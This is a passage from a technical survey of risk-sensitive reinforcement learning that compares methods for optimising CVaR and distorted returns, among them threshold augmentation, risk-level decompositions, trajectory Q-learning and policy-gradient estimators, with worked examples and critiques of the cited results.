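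Greedy action selection may also work in practice when risk is low. Zhou and colleagues added random penalties to a task in which a car has to climb a hill, and trained agents for the mean and for CVaR, Wang and power distortions. With large penalties, the greedy agent rarely learned to complete the task, while an agent with memory did. Both learned good policies when the penalties were small.

A sophisticated agent can fail to maximise its objective even when its returns match its predictions. A more useful check than prediction accuracy is to train agents at several risk levels and evaluate them all at the intended one. In Lim and Malik's three-step task, an agent trained at level 0.9 always takes the riskier reward and achieves a CVaR of 2.04 at level 0.75. The agent trained at level 0.75 achieves only 1.90, so it is not maximising its own objective. Cycling is easier to detect, because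 the preferred action in some state keeps switching during training and the estimated value of earlier states jumps with each switch.

Greedy distortion can still be useful for exploration, where the agent does not have to maximise the distorted return.

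## Algorithms that optimise the distorted return of a whole episode

An agent can maximise the CVaR of a whole episode's return if it keeps track of how far it still is from a suitable threshold. The method starts from the identity that Rojas and Lee used for single rewards, applied here to the return Z:

CVaR at level α = max over s of s − E[(s − Z)⁺]/α

The term (s − Z)⁺ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return Z falls below the threshold s, or 0 if it does not. The best threshold is the α-quantile of the return.

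The agent has to maximise over both policies and thresholds, in either order. If it fixes the threshold s first, it only has to find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall below s. This is an expected-utility problem, so dynamic programming can solve it if the agent keeps track of its past reward. The method Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott published in 2011 does this by adding one number to the state, the remaining threshold x, which starts at s and becomes (x − R)/γ after each reward R.

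### One full pass

Suppose the first step gives a reward of 0 or 4 with equal chance. The agent then chooses between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 0 or 6 with equal chance. There is no discounting, and the CVaR level is 0.4.

The algorithm begins with the last step. With a remaining threshold x, the sure reward of 1 leaves a shortfall of (x − 1)⁺, and the gamble leaves an average shortfall of ½x⁺ + ½(x − 6)⁺. The gamble is better if x is above 2, the sure reward is better if x is between 0 and 2, and they are equally good if x is 2 or is at most 0. The remaining threshold is s after a first reward of 0, and s − 4 after a first reward of 4.

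| Threshold s | Best choice after 0 | Best choice after 4 | Expected shortfall | s − shortfall/0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sure 1 | Either | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Either | Either | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Gamble | Either | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| 4 | Gamble | Either | 1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | Gamble | Sure 1 | 1.25 | **1.875** |
| 6 | Gamble | Either | 2 | 1 |

The best threshold is 5, and the best plan is to gamble after a bad start and take the sure 1 after a good one. This plan returns 0 a quarter of the time, 5 half the time and 6 the remaining quarter, so its CVaR, the average over its worst 40% of episodes, is (0.25 × 0 + 0.15 × 5)/0.4 = 1.875. A greedy agent always takes the sure 1 and gets a CVaR of 1. Always gambling, which is the best policy without memory, gets 1.5.

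Trying every threshold takes a lot of computation in a large problem. A faster procedure sets s to the α-quantile of the current policy's return, finds the best policy for the new s, and repeats. The CVaR never falls, but the procedure can stop before reaching the highest possible CVaR. If it starts at s = 1, the agent takes the sure 1 after a bad start, so half of all episodes return 1. The 0.4-quantile is then 1 again, and the procedure stops with a CVaR of 1.

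Lim and Malik's agent beat the greedy one at exercising stock options. As Ávila Pires and colleagues describe it, the agent tracks the threshold during an episode and uses it to choose actions, but learns only one return distribution for each original state and action. This works in the example because the outcomes of the last choice do not depend on the threshold. But if several decisions remain, the agent may plan to take risks later if its threshold is high and to play safe if it is low, and a single distribution cannot describe the returns of both plans. In the grid world of Zhou and colleagues, this method found a slightly better route than greedy selection but not the best one.

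### Rewarding progress towards the threshold

Bäuerle and Ott's method counts the shortfall only at the end of the episode, so the agent gets no earlier signal of how well it is doing. In tasks without an end, the update has no reward term and only multiplies the average next value by γ, so repeating it shrinks any bounded estimates to zero. The true values, however, are unbounded because the threshold can be arbitrarily high. The method therefore converges to them only from a restricted class of starting estimates, and this restriction is hard to enforce in a neural network.

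Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, solve both problems by paying the agent at each step for reducing the shortfall. The new reward is

x⁺ − (x − R)⁺

With s = 5 in the example, a first reward of 4 counts as 4, and the guaranteed 1 that follows counts as 1. If the first reward is 0, winning the gamble counts as 5 rather than 6, because the last unit lies above the threshold. The modified rewards in an episode always add up to 5 minus the final shortfall, so the best policy does not change. With discounting, the new values never exceed r_max/(1 − γ) in absolute value, where r_max is the largest possible absolute reward. Each update shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ for any bounded starting estimates.

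A general reward formula from Ávila Pires and colleagues gives the same rewards when applied to the shortfall, so Muni and colleagues' main advances are the convergence proof and the learning algorithms built on it. The environment's behaviour does not depend on the threshold, so their Q-learning algorithm can use each observed transition to update its estimates for every threshold. The level α matters only in the final search for a starting threshold, so a single training run covers all levels.

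The algorithms round thresholds to a grid with spacing Δ. Rounding one way gives a lower bound on the best CVaR, and rounding the other way gives an upper bound. If no reward is positive, each bound is within γΔ/((1 − γ)α) of the best CVaR. With rewards between −1 and 0 and γ = 0.99, returns range from −100 to 0. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1 at α = 0.1 then requires about 198,000 thresholds for each state.

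Muni and colleagues used 5,000 thresholds in a small grid world, where a robot lost 1 per step and 10 for entering a crater, and sometimes slipped in an unintended direction. At low α, both Q-learning and exact value iteration achieved a higher CVaR than the risk-neutral policy. The results of the two methods differed somewhat for α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the robot begins to take a longer route around the craters. The tests used lookup tables, so they do not show how well the method works with neural networks.

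### Spectral risk measures

A distorted expectation with concave g is a weighted average of CVaRs, and each CVaR has its own threshold. If the levels are αᵢ and the weights wᵢ, the shortfall terms combine into one function:

h(z) = Σ wᵢ [sᵢ − (sᵢ − z)⁺/αᵢ]

The value of a policy is the highest E[h(Z)] over the thresholds sᵢ. Once the thresholds are fixed, the agent again solves an expected-utility problem with the concave utility function h.

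Suppose the objective in the example gives half its weight to the mean and half to CVaR at level 0.4. Always gambling has a mean of 5 and a CVaR of 1.5, so it scores 3.25. The plan that was best for CVaR alone has a mean of 4 and scores only 2.94. For always gambling, the CVaR threshold is 4, so h has a slope of 1.75 below 4 and 0.5 above it, which means a point of return counts 3.5 times as much below the threshold as above it.

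The algorithm of Moghimi and Ku alternates between taking the thresholds from the estimated return distribution at the start of the episode and training the agent to maximise E[h(Z)] with those thresholds. Because h bends in many places, the agent has to track its discounted reward so far and its current discount factor. The guarantee requires g to have a finite slope at 0, which excludes a risk-averse Wang transform unless the designer caps its slope.

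Moghimi and Ku prove that the value never falls from one round to the next, but not that it reaches the optimum. For CVaR, their procedure is the threshold update that takes little compute, so it would also stop at 1 in the example if it started from the policy that always plays safe. Searching over all combinations of thresholds would avoid this, but they reject it as impractical.

Their experiments suggest that the choice of training objective also affects how well the agent learns. In the simulated landing task, an agent trained on an equal mix of the mean and CVaR at level 0.2 reached a CVaR at level 0.5 of 14.2, while one trained directly for CVaR at level 0.5 reached only 4.1. They attribute such results to pure CVaR ignoring the upper part of the distribution, so that the agent learns little from its successes. But the standard deviations across training runs were about 13, so the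 evidence is weak.

In the trading task, the agent trained for the squared risk function scored 0.46 on that objective, compared with 0.48 for an agent trained on the equal mix and 0.43 for one trained for the mean. The standard deviations were 0.02, so training for the exact distortion had no clear advantage over training for a similar one.

### Distributional dynamic programming

Ávila Pires and colleagues asked which objectives this kind of memory makes possible in general. Their agent carries a running record called stock, which is the negative of the remaining threshold. It learns a return distribution for each combination of state and stock, and chooses the action that gives the best distribution of stock plus remaining return. For finite episodes, they prove that this works in every environment if and only if the objective meets two conditions:

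- If one policy is at least as good as another from every combination of state and stock, it must still be at least as good when the starting combination is random.
- Multiplying all returns by γ must not reverse any ranking.

The first condition corresponds to independence in the theorem of Marthe and colleagues. The theorem's translation condition is no longer necessary, because the stock already contains past reward. The method can therefore optimise any expected utility in finite episodes without discounting.

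For endless tasks, the proof also assumes that the objective changes at most in proportion to the change in the return distribution. This assumption fails when the objective is the probability of a positive return. Suppose the agent can either collect a reward of 1 and stop, or wait and receive nothing. Waiting one more step still allows a positive return later, so at every step it looks as good as collecting, and an agent that always breaks the tie in favour of waiting never collects the reward.

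CVaR fails the first condition, so the agent cannot use it to choose actions. The agent has to minimise expected shortfall instead, and use α only to pick the starting stock from a grid. Ávila Pires and colleagues state that if the shortfall is within ε of its minimum and the grid spacing is ε, the resulting CVaR is within 4ε of the best. This bound seems to omit the division by α. Suppose the agent can choose between a certain return of 0 and a gamble that loses 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise returns 0. The gamble's expected shortfall is never more than 0.01 worse, but its CVaR at level 0.01 is worse by 1. To get CVaR right at low levels, the agent needs much more accurate estimates of the shortfall.

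They also built a neural network agent by adding stock as an input to QR-DQN, and tested it in grid worlds and on the Atari game Pong. In Pong, a single trained agent could reach different target scores depending on its starting stock. This shows that one network can learn different behaviour for different targets, as threshold methods require.

### Tracking a risk level instead

A threshold can take any value, whereas a CVaR level always lies between 0 and 1. Yinlam Chow and colleagues therefore proposed in 2015 to add the current CVaR level to the state instead. Their method builds on an identity for an episode that first moves to state i with probability pᵢ:

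CVaR at level α = min over ζ of Σ ζᵢ × (CVaR at level αζᵢ/pᵢ of the return from state i)

The weights ζᵢ add up to 1, and no level may exceed 1. For the best plan in the threshold example, the minimum is reached with weight 0.625 on the bad start and 0.375 on the good one. These weights give levels of 0.5 and 0.3, and the value is 0.625 × 0 + 0.375 × 5 = 1.875, as before.

Moghimi and Ku use such levels to explain how a trained agent's attitude to risk changes during an episode. In this example, the resulting risk measures do not preserve the policy's optimality, although Moghimi and Ku describe them as doing so. After the bad start, the gamble has a CVaR of 0 at level 0.5, so the sure 1 ranks higher, even though taking it would lower the CVaR of the whole plan to 1.

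Chow and colleagues tried to optimise a policy by choosing the best action separately for each CVaR level. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the identity holds for evaluating a fixed policy, but that this optimisation method can fail. In their counterexample, α = 0.5 and an episode starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, the agent chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 otherwise. In the second state, it always gets 10. Because α and the probability of starting in the first state are both 0.5, the CVaR level in that state equals its weight ζ.

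| Weight ζ on the first state | Value with the gamble | Value with the sure 0 | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Minimum over all ζ | −14 | 0 | 4 |

An agent has to commit to one policy, and the CVaR of that policy is the minimum of its column. The sure 0 is therefore best, with a CVaR of 0. The decomposition lets the agent switch to the gamble whenever ζ exceeds 0.6, so it gives a value of 4, which no policy achieves. It replaces the maximum of a minimum with the minimum of a maximum, which can be larger. A finer grid of levels does not remove this error. Hau and colleagues list several later papers with the same error, and note that it also affects an application to motion planning for automated vehicles.

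The decomposition can also lead to a bad policy. In the threshold example, it gives 2 instead of 1.875. After the bad start, it assigns the gamble and the sure 1 the same value, but if the agent takes the sure 1, the CVaR is only 1.

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* shows that the reported value is too high when a policy depends on the risk level and has no consistent set of levels. A consistent set produces the correct CVaR and also makes the policy take the actions it actually takes. In a three-action version of the counterexample, the algorithm's policy reaches the first state with level 0.5 and takes the second action. The worst half of the policy's episodes all pass through this state, so the correct level there is 1. But at level 1 the policy would take a different action, so no consistent set exists. Policies that ignore the level always have a consistent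 set.

The same example shows that no single policy based on state and risk level is best for every starting level. Starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 each require a different action in the first state, but all three optimal plans reach that state with a risk level of 0.5. The paper therefore recommends training a separate policy for each starting level, as it says threshold methods do. However, Muni and colleagues show that threshold methods can cover all levels in one run, because the best action for a given state and remaining threshold does not depend on α.

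### The exception for quantiles

The decomposition works for value at risk, the α-quantile of the return. The agent can keep the probability of a return below z to at most α by dividing this allowed probability among the states. It chooses both the division and the actions to raise z, so the order of the two choices does not matter.

In the counterexample with α = 0.25, the gamble returns −50 in 20% of all episodes, which is less than α, so the α-quantile is 10. If the agent takes the sure 0 instead, half of all episodes return 0, so the quantile is 0. Hau and colleagues give exact dynamic programming equations for this objective in finite episodes. They also correct an earlier version, which mixed up the lower and upper quantiles where a distribution has gaps.

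### Trajectory Q-learning

Zhou and colleagues propose trajectory Q-learning, in which the agent chooses each action based on the whole history of states and actions. For each history and possible next action, the agent estimates the distribution of the whole episode's return, including rewards already received, and picks the action with the highest distorted expectation. Zhou and colleagues describe this as the first algorithm that can converge to the best policy for every distortion risk measure.

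Their analysis mainly assumes that each action leads to a known next state, so that only rewards are random. The history does not include the rewards received, so past reward remains random in the estimate. This lets the agent judge a sequence of actions by its total return. It can at most find the best sequence that does not react to rewards along the way. In the threshold example, it would always gamble and get a CVaR of 1.5, while an agent that tracks its threshold gets 1.875.

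The claim fails when transitions are random. In the earlier coin example, an agent whose history shows tails on the first flip knows that its past reward is 0. It then compares the same two distributions as a greedy agent and takes the sure 0.01, although always gambling is better when evaluated from the start. Conditioning on more of the past does not help, because the agent still applies the original level to each history separately.

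When the transitions are known, Zhou and colleagues prove that the estimates for a fixed policy converge, and that switching to the actions with the highest distorted expectation never makes the policy worse. They conclude that alternating these two steps leads to the best policy. They have no such guarantee for value iteration, which starts from arbitrary estimates and changes the policy at every update. They prove only that an update does not widen the largest gap between the distorted expectations of two sets of estimates. Their implementation estimates future returns from the next state alone, although the agent's later actions depend on the full history. The version with memory found the better route in their grid world, where only rewards were random.

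### Distortions that are not concave

If g is concave, choosing at random between policies never gives a higher distorted expectation than using the best one alone. With other distortions it can, which makes optimisation harder.

Ávila Pires and colleagues study the average over the best share α of outcomes, whose g is convex. Such an objective suits a search for new algorithms, where one exceptional solution is valuable and poor ones can be thrown away. The identity now has a minimum over thresholds:

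Upper-tail average = min over s of s + E[(Z − s)⁺]/α

The best achievable value is provably the minimum, over thresholds s, of the best value for each s. But an action that is best at the minimising threshold may not achieve that value. Suppose α = 0.5, and the agent can take a sure 4 or a 20% chance of 10. Each option has an upper-tail average of 4. The minimum over s is 5.5, at s = 2.5, where the two options tie. The agent reaches 5.5 only if it gambles with probability 0.625, and it gets 4 if it always chooses the same option. An algorithm for this objective therefore has to find the right mixture of actions as well as the right threshold.

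Quantiles are another case that is not concave, and there the decomposition of Hau and colleagues gives an exact answer.

CPW combines both difficulties because it overweights both tails. With c = 0.71, its value is a weighted sum with roughly 65% of the weight on the mean, 13% on lower-tail averages and 21% on upper-tail averages. If the thresholds for both tails are fixed, state augmentation can solve the resulting expected-utility problem. But the agent must choose the lower-tail thresholds to maximise the value and the upper-tail thresholds to minimise it, and it may also have to randomise. None of the algorithms in this section has a valid general proof for this case, and the hill-climbing tests of Zhou and colleagues did not include CPW. Gradient methods can be applied to CPW without a Bellman equation, but they have other limits.

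### Comparing the methods

For CVaR, threshold augmentation with a search over starting thresholds has the strongest guarantee. The extra input may make learning harder, but there is little evidence for this. In the landing task, Moghimi and Ku's agent had a mean return of 27.4 when trained to maximise the mean, compared with 32.7 for QR-DQN, but the difference was smaller than the standard deviation across runs. The papers do not compare all these methods on a common task, so the sample requirements below are inferred from how each algorithm works.

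| Method | Extra state | Guarantee | Sample cost | Distortions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold augmentation with a full search, including reward redistribution | Remaining threshold | Best policy, up to rounding and estimation error | Low if each transition updates all thresholds, but with more computation | CVaR |
| Lim and Malik's method | Remaining threshold, for choosing actions only | None in general | Close to ordinary distributional learning | CVaR |
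| Spectral method | Discounted reward and discount factor so far | Value never falls between rounds, but may stop short of the best | Higher, since the agent must adapt whenever h changes | Concave g with finite slope |
| Distributional dynamic programming | Stock | Best policy for CVaR, best value for upper-tail averages | One distribution for every state and stock | CVaR and upper-tail averages |
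| Risk-level decomposition for CVaR | Current risk level | Correct for evaluating a fixed policy, not for optimising | Must also find the worst weights at every step | CVaR |
| Risk-level decomposition for quantiles | Current risk level | Best policy in finite episodes | Must also divide the failure budget at every step | Quantiles |
| Trajectory Q-learning | Full history of states and actions | At best, the best fixed sequence of actions when transitions are known | High in long episodes, because histories rarely repeat | Any g, but only in that setting |

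## Estimating policy gradients for distorted returns

A policy gradient method repeatedly changes the policy's parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, in the direction that raises the objective fastest. The agent runs a batch of episodes and estimates this direction from their returns, so the method can optimize the distorted return of the whole episode directly, without a Bellman equation for the objective.

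### Deriving the gradient

Let F(z) be the probability that the return is at most z. Integrating the distorted expectation by parts gives

ρ_g(Z) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − g(F(z))] dz − ∫₋∞^0 g(F(z)) dz

Only F depends on θ, so by the chain rule

∇ρ_g = −∫ g′(F(z)) ∇F(z) dz

The minus sign is there because a higher F(z) means more low returns.

The agent doesn't know ∇F(z), but it can estimate it with the likelihood-ratio trick. The probability of an episode is a product of the environment's probabilities and the policy's action probabilities, and only the latter depend on θ. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

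∇F(z) = E[1{Z ≤ z} ψ], where ψ = Σ ∇ log π(Aₜ | Sₜ)

The sum ψ is called the score of the episode. Moving θ along ψ makes the actions of that episode more likely. Substituting this into the integral gives

∇ρ_g = E[h(Z) ψ], where h′(z) = g′(F(z))

The ordinary policy gradient is E[Zψ], and distortion only replaces the return Z with h(Z). The function h is steeper where g puts more weight. Adding a constant to h doesn't change the gradient, because ψ has mean zero. If g is concave, h is the same utility function that the spectral method builds from its thresholds. Pachal, Maniyar and Prashanth (2025), in *Policy Newton methods for Distortion Riskmetrics*, give the integral formula in terms of the risk function r and credit it to earlier work by Vijayan and Prashanth.

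For CVaR, g′ is 1/α below α and 0 above it. So h rises with slope 1/α up to the α-quantile q and is flat from there on. Setting h to 0 on the flat part gives the familiar formula that Aviv Tamar and colleagues published in 2015:

∇CVaR = (1/α) E[1{Z ≤ q} (Z − q) ψ]

Only episodes with returns below the quantile count.

### Ten episodes

Suppose a batch of ten episodes has the returns in the table below. Each episode's weight in the value is the increase in g across its tenth of the distribution. Its gradient multiplier is h(Z), shifted so that the best episode has 0. The agent computes this multiplier using the slope g′(i/10) between the i-th lowest return and the next. For CVaR at level 0.2, the estimated quantile is the second-lowest return, −40.

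| Return | CVaR at 0.2: weight in value | CVaR at 0.2: gradient multiplier | Wang, η = −0.85: weight in value | Wang, η = −0.85: gradient multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0.5 | −300 | 0.333 | −217 |
| −40 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.170 | −93 |
| −10 | 0 | 0 | 0.124 | −50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.097 | −40 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.078 | −31 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 | −24 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.050 | −18 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.039 | −14 |
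| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.029 | −7 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 0.017 | 0 |

The estimated CVaR is −70 and the Wang value is about −33. The CVaR gradient depends only on the worst of the ten episodes, and following it makes that episode's actions less likely. The second-worst episode has half the weight in the CVaR estimate but contributes nothing to the gradient, because its return equals the estimated quantile.

Under the Wang transform, every episode contributes to the gradient estimate. The multipliers of the two worst episodes differ by 124, and those of the two best differ by 7. For an agent that maximises the mean, these differences are 60 and 30.

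### Bias and variance

The CVaR formula assumes that q is known, but the agent has to estimate it from the same small batch. If the agent used the third-lowest return, −10, as its estimate of q, the multipliers of the two worst episodes would be −450 and −150 instead of −300 and 0.

Estimating the quantile also biases the gradient. Suppose each episode consists of one action, drawn from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1, and the return equals the action. Raising θ by 1 raises the CVaR by 1, so the true gradient is 1. If k episodes lie at or below the estimated quantile, the formula gives (k − 1)/k on average, which is 0.5 for ten episodes at level 0.2 and 0.8 for a hundred at level 0.05. Using the lowest return above these k as the quantile would remove the bias in this example. Here the bias only shortens the step, but with many parameters it could also change the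 direction.

Variance is usually the bigger problem. At α = 0.05, a batch of 100 episodes leaves only 5 for the gradient estimate, and the fifth has a multiplier of 0 because its return is the estimated quantile. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, put the loss of sample efficiency at a factor of 1/α compared with the ordinary policy gradient, so the agent needs about twenty times as many episodes at this α.

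### Flat tails and ignored successes

The CVaR gradient can also vanish. If the two worst returns in the table were both −100, the quantile would also be −100, and all ten multipliers would be 0. Greenberg and colleagues call it a tail barrier when the worst share β of episodes all have the same return and β is larger than α. A small change to the policy then doesn't change the returns in the worst share α, so the true gradient is also zero and better estimates don't help. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes that researchers often overlook this problem because they assume continuous rewards.

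Greenberg and colleagues demonstrate it in a maze where the agent loses 1 point per step, up to 32 points, and gets 16 for reaching the goal. The short route crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and imposes a random penalty, exponentially distributed with a mean of 32 points. The agent therefore loses 6.4 points on average by crossing the zone, but about 76 on average in the worst 5% of cases. The short route has the best mean return, but a longer route has the best CVaR at level 0.05.

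The agent trained with the standard CVaR gradient never learned to take the longer route. During training, it took that route in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of these were among the worst 5%. In most training steps, the agent neither met the guard nor reached the goal in any of the worst episodes, so each returned exactly −32 and the gradient was zero. Greenberg and colleagues call this failure "blindness to success".

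They also bound the probability of escaping from a tail barrier within n updates with N episodes each:

n · exp(−2N(β − α)²)

With α = 0.05, β = 0.25, batches of 400 and a million updates, this is less than 10⁻⁷. The agent escapes only if a batch contains unusually few of the worst returns. Increasing the batch size reduces variance but makes this less likely.

Distortions that give some weight to every outcome are much less vulnerable. The Wang multipliers differ whenever the returns differ, so an unusually good episode always affects the update. It also does so under a mixture of CVaR and the mean, though adding the mean changes the objective.

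### Curricula and importance sampling

Greenberg and colleagues combine two remedies. The first is a curriculum that starts at α = 1, where the agent maximises the mean, and steadily lowers α to its target over the first 80% of training. The agent therefore learns from good episodes early on, and at the start no tail barrier can be wider than α.

The other remedy is importance sampling. The training program makes dangerous conditions more frequent and corrects for this by weighting each episode by the ratio of its true probability to its sampling probability. If the program raised the guard's frequency from 20% to 80%, episodes with the guard would get a weight of 0.25 and episodes without it a weight of 4. The cross-entropy method adjusts the frequencies during training so that the sampled conditions resemble those in the worst share α. If the program could sample exactly from that tail,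 the variance of the gradient would fall to at most α times its previous value.

In the maze, the agent learned the longer route only with both the curriculum and importance sampling. With the curriculum alone, it learned the short route while α was high and kept taking it. With importance sampling alone, it remained blind to success.

In a driving task, the agent had to follow an erratic car for 30 seconds, with a target level of α = 0.01. The car braked hard in only about 4% of episodes. The combined method reduced the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the baselines, while the standard CVaR gradient did worse than an agent trained to optimize the mean. In a third task, the combined method kept five servers running and added more at peak times, whereas the standard method kept eight running throughout.

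The main limitation is that the designer must control the training conditions, which is easy in many simulators but often impossible with real users or patients.

### Capping returns

Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, keep every episode but replace each return above a cap C with C. The agent then maximises

E[min(Z, C)]

They prove that if C is the α-quantile of the best policy's return, any policy that maximises the capped mean also maximises CVaR. In the table, a cap of −10 would leave the two worst returns unchanged and treat the other eight as equally good. A successful episode can now affect the update because the agent compares it with the failures.

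The capped mean is C minus the expected shortfall below C, so this is the threshold objective from the previous section, optimised by policy gradients. The agent's state includes its total reward so far, and its reward at each step is the increase in the capped total. Without discounting, these are the same per-step rewards that Muni and colleagues use for value iteration and Q-learning.

The right cap C is unknown at the start, so the algorithm moves C slightly towards the current policy's α-quantile after every update. It also sets a minimum cap to keep the agent from converging to a policy that does nothing. The CVaR of any known policy is a safe minimum, because it cannot exceed the α-quantile of the best policy.

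The theorem does not guarantee that this procedure finds the right cap. The procedure can stop too early, like the faster threshold search in the previous section. In the same example, a safe minimum cap of 1.5 can leave the agent at a CVaR of 1 when 1.875 is possible.

Mead and colleagues compared return capping with the standard CVaR gradient and with their own CVaR version of PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update. They made the maze harder by charging for every step, not just the first 32. The results of six training runs for each method were:

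| Method | Learned the longer route | Learned the short route | Did not learn to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR version of PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Standard CVaR gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |

In a discrete maze, return capping and the CVaR version of PPO both found the best route reliably, but return capping needed only about half as many steps. In a route-planning task, the two methods performed similarly, except that two of the eight PPO runs failed.

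The choice of minimum cap had a large effect in both mazes. Setting it to the best policy's quantile, the correct cap according to the theorem, led agents to the short route. A much lower minimum worked better, probably because the agent was at first indifferent to the length of its route and explored more. On a spacecraft landing task, the method needed the CVaR of a risk-neutral policy as its minimum, and training that policy took another 400,000 steps.

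Another remedy is to build the policy as a mixture of a risk-neutral and a risk-averse part, as in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024). This works best when the risk-neutral and risk-averse actions are the same in most states. In the landing task, where these actions differ, Mead and colleagues found that the mixture became risk-neutral.

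Kim and Min developed a predictive approach, starting with a CVaR gradient method in 2024. In the 2026 version, as Muni and colleagues describe it, the agent learns to predict the probability that an episode will end in the tail and the episode's value if it does. These predictions provide a signal at every step, but the agent has to train two predictors, and the method only covers episodes of limited length.

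### Estimators for other risk measures

Tamar and colleagues also derived a gradient for coherent risk measures in general, including every distorted expectation with concave g. According to Pachal and colleagues, the method must solve an optimisation problem for each gradient estimate, and its proof shows convergence only in the limit, without a rate.

L. A. Prashanth and colleagues extended gradient methods to prospect theory in 2016. They estimated the prospect-theoretic value from sorted returns, and estimated its gradient by randomly changing all the parameters at once and measuring the effect on that value. This works without a formula for the gradient, but the estimates are noisy when there are many parameters.

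Vijayan and Prashanth later proved a convergence rate for distorted expectations using the likelihood-ratio estimator. Pachal and colleagues list the number of episodes required as proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the remaining size of the gradient, compared with 1/ε⁴ for REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm for the mean. The mean is itself a distorted expectation, so it would be surprising if the general problem needed so many fewer episodes. The two rates probably use different measures of accuracy. If Vijayan and Prashanth's rate is for the squared size of the gradient, it also becomes 1/ε⁴ when restated in terms of the size itself.

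The gradient can be zero at a saddle point, where the objective still rises in some direction, as well as at a maximum. Pachal and colleagues therefore developed a Newton method that also estimates second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes. The method reaches a point where the gradient is within a tolerance ε of zero and the objective does not curve noticeably upwards in any direction. The number of episodes it needs is proportional to ε^(−3.5), so halving ε requires about 11 times as many episodes.

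The proof assumes that the first three derivatives of the distortion function are bounded. This excludes the Wang transform and CPW, whose slopes are unbounded, and CVaR, whose g has a kink at α. The distortion function for the worst of n draws meets the assumption if n is a whole number. Pachal and colleagues tested the method on three control tasks and found risk-seeking policies with a higher mean return than the risk-neutral version. A risk-neutral agent that had found its optimum would have had a mean at least as high, so the tests show that distortion can help the search for a good policy, but they provide little evidence about whether the agent had the intended attitude to risk.

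### Removing the bias with polynomials

Cao, Hu and Hu (2026), in *Estimation, Sensitivity Analysis, and Optimization of Distortion Risk Measures via Simulation*, show how to avoid the bias that comes from plugging a small sample into a distortion function. They start from the fact that a term pⁿ in the risk function corresponds to the expected worst of n draws. If r(p) = p², for example, the agent can run two episodes and record the lower return. The average over any number of such pairs is an unbiased estimate of the distorted expectation.

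This also gives the policy gradient as E[min(Z₁, Z₂)(ψ₁ + ψ₂)], which can be estimated without bias and without computing quantiles or F. The expected maximum of several draws has a similar gradient.

Cao and colleagues prove that a fixed number of draws and a fixed set of known quantiles are enough for an exact estimate if and only if the distortion function is piecewise polynomial. CVaR's distortion function is in this class, but its quantile still has to be estimated. For functions outside the class, such as the Wang transform, they use polynomial approximations. If the distortion function jumps, as it does for the median, the gradient also contains a term for the movement of the quantile at the jump.

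Their algorithm treats the simulator as a black box. It changes each parameter slightly in both directions, compares the results, and updates its quantile estimates as it runs. Over k iterations, the error in the estimated value shrinks at a rate close to k^(−1/2), and the error in the gradient at a rate close to k^(−1/3). If the objective has a single, strongly curved optimum, the error in the parameters shrinks at a rate close to k^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many iterations.

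These estimators suit designs with a few parameters, such as a portfolio or a stock level, because they change parameters one at a time, and a neural network has too many for that. The theory also assumes that outcomes have a continuous, positive density, which rules out the flat tails that make CVaR gradients vanish.

### The spectral actor-critic

The estimators above judge an episode as a whole, so they can't tell which of its actions caused a bad return. Actor-critic methods address this by training a second network, the critic, to predict what follows each action. In *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, the critic learns the whole distribution of the remaining return G. The value of an action is

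E[h(s + cG)]/c

where s is the discounted reward so far and c is the current discount factor. The algorithm updates h in the same way as Moghimi and Ku's earlier spectral method, but it can also handle continuous actions, such as drug doses or steering angles.

For a finite set of states and actions, the paper proves that the policy converges to the best one when h is fixed. When h also changes, the value never falls and the gradient approaches zero along some sequence of updates, which does not rule out a local optimum.

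The agent can also learn offline, from a fixed set of recorded data. The main danger is that it may learn to prefer actions that the data hardly cover, because the critic overestimates their value. One version of the algorithm imitates the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(advantage/λ), where the advantage is the action's value minus the policy's average value. With λ = 1, an action with an advantage of 1 counts about 2.7 times as much as an average one. Another version adds a penalty for departing from the recorded actions.

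The online tests included a simulated HIV treatment with variable drug effects. The objective was 0.4 times the mean plus 0.6 times CVaR at level 0.1. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert policy gets 100.

| Agent | Mean return | CVaR at level 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, trained for the mean | 71.7 | 44.6 |
| TD3 with the whole-episode objective | 100.3 | 53.8 |
| DSAC, trained for the mean | 81.2 | 27.7 |
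| DSAC with greedy distortion | 87.9 | 30.8 |

The whole-episode agent had a much higher CVaR than the greedy one, but most of this gap is due to the algorithm, since TD3 trained for the mean already had a higher CVaR than both DSAC agents. The risk-sensitive objective added 9.2 points to TD3's CVaR and 3.1 to DSAC's, while the standard deviations across runs were between 5 and 11. A fairer comparison on a trading task used TD3 for both agents. Greedy distortion made the policy more conservative, and its mean return was lower at higher risk aversion.

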